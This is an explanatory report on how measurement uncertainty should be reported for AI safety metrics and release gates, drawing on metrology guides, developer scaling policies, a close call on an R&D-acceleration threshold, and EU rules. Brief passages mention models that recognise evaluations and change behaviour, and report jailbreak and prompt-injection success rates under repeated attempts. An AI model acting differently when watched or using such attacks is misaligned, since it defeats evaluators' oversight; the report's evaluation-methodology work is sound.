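# Reporting measurement uncertainty in AI safety metrics and thresholds

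## What safety gates and measurement uncertainty are

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI system does or can do, to help assess whether it could cause harm. The tester gives the system a set of questions, prompts or tasks, called items. A grader (a person, a program or another AI model) labels each response, and the tester combines the labels into a number. A gate is a fixed limit on that number, used to decide, for example, whether the system can be released or needs stronger safeguards first.

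*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a safety gate. The paper is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. In the example, an organisation has a new AI system for process analysis and a risk threshold of 0.25. Testing and field data put the system's risk score at 0.18. Because this is below the threshold, the organisation considers the system acceptable for deployment. The example gives no uncertainty for the score, so a reader cannot tell whether the gap of 0.07 is wide or narrow.

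Suppose the score had come with a standard uncertainty, u, of either 0.02 or 0.10 (both values are invented). Here u is roughly the typical distance between the estimate and the values that the true score could plausibly have. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide to pass-or-fail decisions based on measurements, gives the probability that the true value is at or below an upper limit T as Φ((T − y)/u), where y is the estimate and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. The formula assumes that a bell curve describes what the tester knows about the true value, and that the tester knew little about it before measuring.

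With u = 0.02, the limit lies 3.5 standard uncertainties above the score, and the probability that the system respects it is 99.98%. With u = 0.10, the limit lies only 0.7 standard uncertainties away and the probability drops to 76%. That leaves about one chance in four that the organisation has just accepted a system whose true score is over the limit. (A margin of two standard uncertainties would run from −0.02 to 0.38 here. If a risk score cannot be negative, the bell curve is a rough fit, but cutting off the impossible part only moves the 76% to 75%.)

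The example illustrates a style of reasoning, and elsewhere Lee and colleagues do ask for confidence intervals and for a calculation of how uncertainty carries through to the result. Still, the bare comparison reflects common practice. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets with a scoring rule. In 166 of them (79%), the main or only metric was a proportion of pass-or-fail outcomes, and benchmarks typically reported it as a single figure with no interval. Yet 94% acknowledged uncertainty somewhere, usually in a disclaimer. The reviewers coded the benchmarks by hand and regard the counts as indicative. A disclaimer is little use at a gate because it doesn't quantify the uncertainty, so nobody can compare it with the distance between the result and the limit.

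### Two kinds of gate

Some gates put an upper limit on bad behaviour, such as the percentage of prompts to which the system may give harmful answers. Others set a level of capability at which safeguards become compulsory, such as a success rate on tasks that resemble the steps of a cyberattack. Company policies and laws contain gates too. Lee and colleagues mention one threshold of each kind, harm probability and autonomous capability, among those that developers and regulators set. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of AI scientists, notes that developers often define risk thresholds through the results of model evaluations.

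The two kinds can give different results for the same system. Yu and colleagues compare GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with the later GPT-5. GPT-5 is better at nearly everything, and this may make it score worse on a safety test. It could help with weapon design, for example, while GPT-2 could not. A system can therefore have a low rate of harmful answers and still reach a capability level that calls for safeguards.

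The effect of a false pass depends on the gate. If the gate limits bad behaviour, a false pass lets through a system that actually gives harmful answers more often than the limit allows. If the gate is a capability level, a false pass places a system below the level when it has actually reached it, so the system goes into use without the safeguards the gate should trigger. The opposite mistake, a false alarm, leads the developer to hold back or rework a system that was within its limit, or to pay for safeguards that the system did not need.

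At both gates, a false pass occurs when the measured value is too low, but the causes differ. A grader that overlooks harmful answers lowers the measured harmful-answer rate. A broken tool in the test environment, or too few attempts at the task, lowers a capability score, so ordinary technical faults make a system look safer at a capability gate. Passing a capability gate amounts to ruling out a given harmful capability, and Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that the tests available then were not sufficient to do that.

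### Error, bias and uncertainty

The measurand is the specific quantity that the tester wants to measure. The error of a result is the difference between the result and the measurand. Nobody can know the error exactly, because that would require knowing the measurand exactly.

JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), the basic international guide to measurement uncertainty, divides error into two parts. Random error varies unpredictably from one observation to the next, and more observations usually reduce its effect on the average. Systematic error, or bias, pushes results in one direction and does not average out. A grader that misses one harmful answer in five will do so whether the test has 500 prompts or 50,000. A tester who knows about a bias can correct for it, and JCGM assumes that testers have corrected for every significant bias they recognise. But they cannot know the exact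 size of the correction needed, so the remaining doubt is part of the measurement uncertainty.

Uncertainty is thus a different thing from error. JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023) describes it as the doubt about the measurand's true value that remains after the measurement. A result can be almost exactly right by luck and still carry a large uncertainty. There are a few standard ways to put a number on that doubt:

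- The standard uncertainty, u, expresses it as a standard deviation.
- The expanded uncertainty, U, is u times a stated factor, often 2.
- A coverage interval is a range that contains the measurand with a stated probability, given the information available. If a bell curve fits, the range from y − 2u to y + 2u covers about 95%. For the risk score of 0.18 with u = 0.02, that is 0.14 to 0.22.

Statisticians build such intervals in two ways, and the results mean different things. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that would produce intervals containing the measurand about 95% of the time if testers repeated the whole evaluation many times. The 95% describes the procedure, not the probability that a particular interval contains the measurand. A 95% credible interval comes from using the test data to update a prior distribution, which represents how plausible each value seemed before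 the test. For anyone who accepts the prior and the model of the data, there is a 95% probability that the measurand lies in that interval.

Credible and confidence intervals are usually close when there is plenty of data and the prior is vague. With only a handful of harmful answers they can differ, and the choice of prior starts to matter. The 99.98% and 76% above belong with credible intervals because they are conformance probabilities, meaning the probability, given the measurement, that the measurand is on the permitted side of the gate. A confidence interval alone does not give a conformance probability.

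### Where the uncertainty comes from

Four sources of uncertainty matter for a safety evaluation. The most familiar is sampling. A test contains a limited number of items, and a different set would have given a somewhat different result. Many AI systems also answer the same prompt differently on different occasions.

Differences between the test and real use are harder to handle. Real users ask different things, phrase them differently and have longer conversations. The system may also behave differently. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific review, notes that some models can distinguish an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour in response. Adding more test prompts will not fix this if the system recognises all of them as a test.

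The instruments in an AI evaluation are the graders and the test environments. Yu and colleagues built a trial benchmark on how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems, and used a language model as the grader. On 30 sampled items, its labels exactly matched an expert's 77% of the time. The two disagreed mainly where the expert inferred meaning beyond the text's explicit wording, a pattern that looks more like bias than random noise.

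The last source of uncertainty is the choice of metric. A precise number may still be a poor measure of the harm people care about. Yu and colleagues give the example of a toxicity score that falls from 0.48 to 0.23. The score has roughly halved, but this doesn't show that users' exposure to harm has too, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to real-world harm.

Adding test items of the same kind reliably reduces only the sampling part of the uncertainty. It is also the part that a standard formula can estimate from the counts alone, so an interval printed next to a benchmark score may well cover only sampling uncertainty. JCGM warns that omitting a source that contributes meaningfully to the uncertainty can lead to wrong pass-or-fail decisions.

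### What metrology offers

Metrology, the science of measurement, has dealt with uncertain numbers and fixed limits for decades. Its central text is the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, metrology's highest authority, recognised that laboratories had no agreed way to express uncertainty and asked its bureau, the BIPM, to address the problem. According to the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), the BIPM sent a questionnaire to 32 national laboratories, and 21 had replied by early 1979. Almost all wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on which. A working group produced a short recommendation in 1980, and seven international organisations expanded it into the GUM, published in 1993. The JCGM took charge of the GUM after 1997 and issued a lightly corrected edition in 2008.

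The GUM begins by saying that a result cannot be compared with a value in a specification without some indication of the result's quality, which is the problem in the 0.18 example. But it covers only how to calculate and state an uncertainty. The committee's 2012 companion guide, JCGM 106, covers what to decide once the uncertainty is known. The text, as reprinted by OIML, the international organisation for legal metrology, describes the two kinds of wrong decision and shows how to calculate their probabilities. One of its examples is a limit of 10 nanograms of mercury per litre of waste water, which has the same form as a cap on harmful answers. The guide treats the choice of limit as a business or policy decision.

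The GUM mainly covers well-defined physical quantities with an essentially unique value, such as the length of a steel bar at a stated temperature. An AI model's harmful-answer rate, however, depends on who is asking, what they ask and what counts as harmful. JCGM now takes a broader view of measurement that includes virtual objects and computational processes, so AI systems are not excluded in principle. In practice, the methods will be only as good as the definition of the measurand, which is a weak point of AI evaluations.

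Keller, Steed and Bergman make a similar diagnosis in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, written for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards agency. They argue that many AI evaluations lack a precise statement of what was measured, and that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. Their open questions include how evaluators should identify, quantify and communicate uncertainty. Song and colleagues add that developers have a reason to want better measurement, because it would reduce the need for large safety margins. The more precise a developer's measurement, the closer the developer can go to a limit while still being confident of respecting it.

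### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants to release a chat assistant, and the gate is a harmful-answer rate of at most 5%. This example and its figures are invented. The test has 500 prompts in 50 scenario families. Each family has ten variations on one situation, such as a user asking for help getting into someone else's email account. An automated grader flags 15 of the 500 responses as harmful, a rate of 3.0%.

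The limit corresponds to 25 flagged responses, and the assistant had 15, so it is under the limit by ten responses, or 2 percentage points. Whether that margin is enough depends on how many standard uncertainties fit into it, and the developer has not worked out any of the components. The reasoning that accepted a score of 0.18 against a threshold of 0.25 would let the developer go ahead without doing so. The 15 flagged responses may come from 15 different families, or ten of them may come from a single family in which the assistant failed every time. The grader may have missed some harmful answers and flagged some harmless ones. Nobody has yet compared the 500 prompts with what real users will ask, or settled whether a mildly rude reply and a working recipe for poison should count the same.

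## What existing gates and rules say about uncertainty

A tester first needs to find the gate's written text and check whether it contains a number, what that number measures, who decides, and what they do when a result is too close to call. In the invented example, the text is a single line, a harmful-answer rate of at most 5%, which doesn't specify who decides or how to handle close results. The gates that AI companies publish come with many pages of explanation, but few contain a number, and they offer little guidance on close results.

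A gate's wording can also change between versions of a policy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, put five versions of its safety policy into effect between February and July 2026, and at least two of them reworded a gate. A result from March may therefore have been judged against a different gate from a result from August.

### Anthropic's gates

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Its gates are capability thresholds. For models that reach one, Anthropic plans its own protections and recommends more ambitious ones for the whole industry.

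| Gate | What reaches it | Figures in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | A model can significantly help people with a basic technical background to make and use them | None |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | A model can replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Illustrations only, such as "hundreds" of experts |
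| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on a system that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic effects later | None |
| Automated research and development (R&D) | Models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, or AI progress doubles for reasons that probably involve automation | Replacement at no more than 5 times the cost; 2 times the pace of progress |

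Only the last gate has numerical thresholds. The others depend on phrases like "significantly help", so two careful people could disagree about whether the same test results meet that description.

The wording of Anthropic's R&D gate allows for some uncertainty. A doubling counts if the company can "observe or expect" it, and it need only be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of it. So if Anthropic cannot tell whether AI or extra computing power caused a doubling, the plausibility condition still holds, and the doubt counts in favour of stronger safeguards. "Expect" is vaguer, since someone could fairly say they expect a doubling whether they put the chance at 55% or 95%.

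Anthropic leaves close results to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy. They make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The company says it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, so it asks for a strong argument instead. Its table of thresholds sets no minimum sample size, confidence level or margin.

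Earlier versions of Anthropic's RSP had more numbers, but at least one was set before Anthropic had defined what it would measure. In an online discussion, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter quotes a gate from the first version (2023): a model would count as showing early signs of autonomous self-replication if it succeeded on 50% of the tasks in an appendix. The commenter found that the appendix contained a plan to design the evaluations later, with outside advice.

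The first version also called for a sixfold "scaling buffer", meaning room for a model to grow before it became dangerous. This resembles a guard band, the gap that testers leave between a gate and the limit they actually apply to a measured value. But in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) concedes that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. It could not confidently predict one with its techniques, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated the margin only in words, allowing the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds.

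In February 2026 Anthropic handled an unclear result differently. Its policy at the time required a written case about misalignment risks once a model crossed an earlier version of the R&D gate. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, because it had promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Acting as if a gate has been crossed is a sensible response to doubt when the gate only requires a report, but it would be much more burdensome if the gate stopped a release.

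Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the policy changes since the previous report. Anyone comparing verdicts between the two reports therefore has to check the wording of the thresholds first, because a revised threshold can move a model from "not met" to "met" or keep it at "not met".

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

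The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework have two layers. One layer consists of the levels that call for safeguards, which are the High and Critical levels at OpenAI and the Critical Capability Levels at Google DeepMind. Like Anthropic's, these levels are defined mostly in words rather than numbers. One of the few exceptions is an OpenAI level for AI self-improvement, which a model reaches if it helps produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

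The second layer consists of test scores that prompt a closer look. OpenAI calls them indicator thresholds and Google DeepMind calls them alert thresholds. A score this high means that the model may have reached the dangerous level, or may soon. At OpenAI, an internal committee called the Safety Advisory Group then reviews the evidence and can ask for more research if it cannot tell whether the model has reached that level.

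An alert set below the actual gate handles close results better than a single threshold, because a borderline score leads to more testing. If the alert is low enough, it also serves partly as a guard band. But neither framework bases the distance between the alert and the gate on a measured uncertainty, so readers can't tell how much measurement error that distance allows for.

### A result of 1.97 against a gate of 2

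Anthropic has already had a very close call on its R&D gate, which depends on whether the rate of progress has doubled. The policy defines doubling as making two years of progress at the baseline rate in one year. Suppose computing power and efficiency each grow threefold a year at baseline, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubled progress is then an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9). Someone who thought it meant an 18-fold gain would declare the gate reached when the rate of progress was only about 1.3 times the baseline (log 18 / log 9).

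The policy has two baselines, and progress must be twice as fast as both. One is the pace that Anthropic thinks it would manage if AI added little to its research. The other is the fastest pace it has kept up without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models. The trend must also look likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic judged the threshold unmet but said it was less confident in this assessment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below 2.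 Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

METR thought that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than the public wording, "less than two", which came with no interval. METR's later estimate of Anthropic's acceleration offers rough support for this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives that estimate as about 2, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3. It covers a later period and uses a different baseline, so it can only suggest how wide the uncertainty around 1.97 might have been.

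The interval is lopsided around 2, as intervals for ratios often are, but nearly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. If it is a 95% interval and a normal distribution fits on that scale, the standard uncertainty is (ln 3 − ln 1.3)/3.92, or about 0.21. The distance from 1.97 to the gate is ln(2/1.97), or 0.015, which is only 0.07 standard uncertainties. The probability that the true factor was below 2 is then 53%. If it is an 80% interval, the probability is 52%. With an uncertainty of 0.21, Anthropic would have needed an estimate of about 1.4 to be 95% sure that the true factor was below the gate.

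METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Collecting more data of the same kind might not have helped much, because this uncertainty comes from how to read the evidence. The data points are also successive models, which arrive a few times a year.

People who looked at the question still reached different conclusions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". After reading METR's later assessment together with the policy, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically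 accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text.

Some of the confusion comes from the baseline, because a factor of 2 against one baseline need not be a factor of 2 against another. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. The estimate Mowshowitz describes compares recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's gate uses progress without significant AI contributions as its baseline.

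On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card describing Claude Mythos 5.2's capabilities and safety tests, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both judgments can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's direction.

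Letting expectations count makes sense because benchmark results lag behind the research that produced them, so a developer that waits for a clear trend may strengthen its safeguards too late. But it also means outsiders can no longer check much. Anthropic has not disclosed which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it redacted METR's discussion of some of its forecasts.

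METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and agreed with its conclusion on automated R&D, but found the evidence for it inadequate. Part of that evidence was a survey of Anthropic's own staff about how they used its models. In its summary of the survey, Anthropic had counted a missing answer to one question as a "no". In a hypothetical survey of 20 people, that would shift the result by five percentage points. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this, a problem that a larger sample would not fix.

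### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act is law, but its accuracy requirement covers only "high-risk" systems. These include systems for certain uses in education, law enforcement and public services, as well as some products that already need a third-party safety assessment. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) analyses Article 15, which requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no number. "Accuracy" here means how well a system does the job it was designed for, so the provider (usually the developer) also has to choose the metric.

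The provider must list its metrics, justify them, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people. In most cases it then assesses its own compliance. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe no duty to report a confidence interval or a standard uncertainty. A provider could presumably report 94% accuracy in the same way whether it tested 50 cases or 50,000, although an authority might well ask for more.

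European standards bodies are working on a standard for accuracy and robustness. Following it will be optional, but providers that do will be legally presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to cover procedure, such as how to select and validate metrics, and to leave providers and enforcement agencies to decide what level is acceptable. There is time to improve on this because a July 2026 amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review (July 2026) reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

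For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act imposes separate duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Companies can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's chapter on safety and security comes closer to a rule about uncertainty than the Act's accuracy duty does, because signatories agree to include a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for the limits of the assessment, such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, for changes after the test, and for safeguards that may work less well than hoped. But the code does not fix the margin's size or give a method for calculating it, so two signatories with the same test result could choose very different margins and both follow the code.

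Company policies can also influence law. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic addresses legal requirements that differ from its policy in separate documents, so a tester working on one of its models might have to check two texts with different thresholds for what sounds like the same risk.

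### Technical guidance

The remaining texts are advice. NIST released an initial public draft of its guide to automated benchmark tests, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as preliminary and meant for voluntary use. One of the guide's three main parts covers analysing and reporting results, which is the natural place for advice on uncertainty. The guide was still a draft when a group of governments cited it that July.

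*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, is a guide for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. Several of its recommendations affect uncertainty directly. Evaluators should define what they are measuring before they start, choose enough items and repeated trials for adequate statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference), and compare an automated grader's labels with human judgments on a representative sample. If they change the prompts or scoring rules, they should record each change and its effect on the results.

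However, the Network's guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it gives evaluators no advice on what to do with a score just below a gate. It mainly covers capability tests, and it excludes tests of how often a model tends to behave in a certain way and tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests.

These rules offer very little guidance for the invented chat assistant. A test of its harmful-answer rate is outside the scope of the Network's guide. The AI Act's accuracy duty would apply only if the assistant counted as a high-risk system, and even then it would not supply a limit. The developer set the 5% limit itself, so it also has to decide how uncertainty will count, and it should write this down as a decision rule before anyone runs the test.

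### Should gates be numeric?

People who want gates fixed in advance worry about discretion. In *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a discussion of the policy's 2024 rewrite, one critic objects that staff now design evaluations as they go and send the evidence to a chief executive with a strong incentive to deploy. A numeric gate reduces this discretion, because a company that sets a limit of 5% and gets a result of 7% has to admit that it failed or change the limit in public.

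In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes the related complaint that companies' published claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too general for anyone to verify or disprove.

Anthropic argues that nobody knows enough yet to specify the right tests in advance, and that flexibility lets evaluators respond to what they learn. Its own history partly supports this, since it set a 50% limit before it had the tasks and required a buffer that it could not demonstrate. The critic of the 2024 rewrite asks why the company needed more flexibility after a year of experience, when it presumably knew more about the risk. Perhaps knowing more did not make the judgment easier. As models approached the R&D gate, Anthropic found it harder to rule out that they had crossed it. But this makes the critic's worry more pressing, because the most subjective decisions now come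 when the commercial stakes are highest.

A different objection is that a number can make a value judgment look like a technical fact. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues use the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never reported a case could score about as well. Accuracy counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, though few patients would consider them equally bad. Deciding how many of each to tolerate is a value judgment, which more precise measurement can't settle.

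This is true, but it applies equally to gates written in words. Deciding what counts as "significantly" helping someone to build a weapon also means deciding how much risk to accept, and readers are even less able to see where the limit is. The value judgment is a reason to publish an explanation of the limit, not a reason to leave out the number.

Both opponents and supporters of numeric gates can cite the 1.97 as their best example. Opponents can point out that a difference of 0.03 decided the outcome, in a quantity that might plausibly have been 1.3 or 3. Supporters can reply that METR could criticise "less than a factor of 2" only because the policy gave a number to compare the figures with. If the policy had said only "dramatic acceleration", METR could still have disagreed with Anthropic, but it would have found it much harder to show how close the result was.

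METR also needed access to private data, which most readers will never have. People can check a number only if they can see the evidence behind it, which is why Cotra puts publishing evidence ahead of verifying companies' claims. She also thinks the field needs far more published evidence before it can seriously discuss safety standards.

A numeric gate with a stated uncertainty is clearly better than a verbal one for something countable, such as harmful answers to a defined set of prompts. A number is harder to defend for a model's ability to replace a weapons expert, because there is no agreed unit for it. The people who judge that ability could still attach a probability to their judgment. "Plausible" might mean 10% or 50%, and a board deciding whether to release a model would want to know which.

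## Defining the quantity and choosing the metric

"A harmful-answer rate of at most 5%" doesn't specify which version of the assistant the limit covers, which prompts, how often a user may retry, or what counts as harmful. Two testers could make different choices on these points, measure without error, and get 1% and 30%. So the developer has to write down the measurand, the exact quantity to be measured, before estimating any uncertainty.

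In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) offer a template for defining the quantity to be measured. They study jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a system comply with requests it would normally refuse. Their definition of a success rate specifies a criterion for success, a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack (such as the attacker's resources), and a rule for combining individual results into a rate.

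The criterion describes what an ideal expert would decide, and the grader only estimates that decision. If a developer defines harm as "whatever our grader flags", there is no grader error by definition, but the number may no longer relate to anything users care about. Chouldechova and colleagues give "contains the word 'hibiscus'" as an example of a definition of bad behaviour that is perfectly precise but irrelevant.

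For the invented chat assistant, the developer might choose the following.

| Element | Choice in the invented example | A choice that gives a different quantity |
|---|---|---|
| System | The release version, with its standing instructions, output filter and default settings | The same model without the filter |
| Inputs | Single messages about situations of the kind that the 50 scenario families represent | The 500 test prompts themselves |
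| Attempts | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt, any of which may be harmful |
| Harm | A trained reviewer applying the written policy would find that the answer gives real help with causing harm; rudeness does not count | Any answer that is not a refusal |
| Averaging | Every family counts equally | Only the worst family counts |

The measurand is the probability that the release version, with its safeguards on, gives a harmful answer at the first attempt when given a prompt picked at random from such situations, with every family equally likely.

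Naming the model is not enough to define the quantity, because an attack's success rate can vary widely with the environment, the safeguards and the number of attempts. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's figures for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the system reads, against Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time at the first attempt without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

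At a capability gate, the hard part is usually linking the task to the ability that worries people. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, gives the example of a model that finds errors testers planted in published laboratory protocols. That isn't direct evidence that the model can help someone rescue a failed experiment. A tester can define the error-finding measure exactly and still know little about the model's ability to give that help.

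### These questions or questions like them

Evaluators can easily make the choice in the "Inputs" row without noticing. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions that the test could have contained. The same distinction applies to a harmful-answer rate. The estimate may be 3.0% for both versions of the rate, but the uncertainty differs.

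Suppose p is the probability that the assistant answers a particular prompt harmfully. If the tester reruns the same n prompts, only the assistant's randomness can change the result, and the squared standard uncertainty is the average of p(1 − p) divided by n. A fresh set of prompts would have different values of p, so the squared standard uncertainty for the wider population also includes the variance of p between prompts, divided by n.

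Two extreme cases show the difference. If the assistant always answers the same 15 prompts harmfully and never the other 485, the rate on this test is exactly 3.0%, with no sampling uncertainty at all. The rate on similar prompts still has a standard uncertainty of √(0.03 × 0.97/500), or 0.76 percentage points. If instead every prompt has the same 3% chance of a harmful answer, u is 0.76 points for both quantities. A single run through the test can't distinguish these cases, but repeated runs can. (The 0.76 treats the prompts as unrelated, which is optimistic when they come in families of ten.)

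Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, the usual formula (the standard deviation of the results divided by √n) gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy, which covers a wider population of questions, but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed questions in the benchmark. Two language models may also differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population. NIST recommends statistical models that can narrow the intervals further but require more assumptions.

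A gate meant to protect users needs the generalized rate, because most users will send prompts other than these 500. The benchmark rate suits a narrower purpose, such as checking whether an update caused a regression on a fixed test. Even the generalized rate covers only prompts like those in the test, and real users may send a different mix.

### One attempt or many

A user who gets a refusal can ask again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one in k attempts is 1 − 0.99^k. That is 9.6% for ten attempts and 63% for 100. Evaluators use several metrics, which suit different worries:

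- The average rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, where "success" in an attack means a harmful answer. It describes what happens to people who ask once.
- "Any success in k", often written pass@k, is the share of items on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. It fits an attacker who can retry cheaply and can recognise a success.
- "All k succeed", written pass^k, is the share of items on which every attempt succeeds. It fits someone who has to rely on the result without checking it.
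- The worst-category rate is the highest rate in any group of items, which matters when a good average could hide one serious weakness.

These metrics can give very different results. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results for AI agents that attempted each of 507 business tasks 20 times. The model Kimi-K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success rate and second by the share of tasks completed all 20 times. For a cyberattack capability gate, it may be right to count a task as completed if any of the 20 attempts succeeds, since an attacker can often see whether an exploit worked. Reliability matters more where a failed attempt wastes months of laboratory work.

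The 63% figure applies when every prompt has the same 1% failure rate. If the assistant always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, the any-in-100 rate is still 1%. Any other spread of failure rates with the same average gives a result between 1% and 63%, if repeated attempts at a prompt are independent. So a tester can't calculate the risk from retries from the average rate alone.

Real results show this flattening. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong prompt injections succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been about 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100.

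Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, account for differences between prompts by fitting a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities, to the success rates of individual prompts. From 100 attempts per prompt, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of attempts. Of two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, the one that was weaker at a single attempt was ahead by the 15th.

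A tester who has run each prompt N times can estimate the any-in-k rate for any k smaller than N. For a prompt with C successes, *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the unbiased estimate as 1 minus the number of ways to choose k runs from the N − C failures, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all N. With 2 successes in 20 runs and k = 5, the estimate is 44.7%. The simple formula, 1 − (1 − p)^k, gives 41.0% when p is the observed 10%, and it underestimates the rate on average. If C is 0, the unbiased estimate is 0 for every k, even though the true probability may be higher.

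The worst-category rate can be high because of chance or bad test items. If all 50 families in the invented example had a true rate of 3% and each were tested with ten prompts, there would be an 83% chance that at least one family showed a rate of 20% or more. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at a large jailbreak comparison that reported success rates above 80% for political prompts. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy in question for one of the ten prompts in that category, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two.

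### Comparing attack success rates

An attack success rate is the share of harmful requests on which an attack succeeds. Researchers use it to rank attacks and systems. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that, for such a comparison, the rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each rate must be a valid measurement of the quantity it estimates.

One study reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one. The new method sampled 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings, and selected the highest-scoring one for grading. The established method sampled only one response per request. With 392 tries, even a method with a 1% chance of success per try would succeed at least once 98% of the time.

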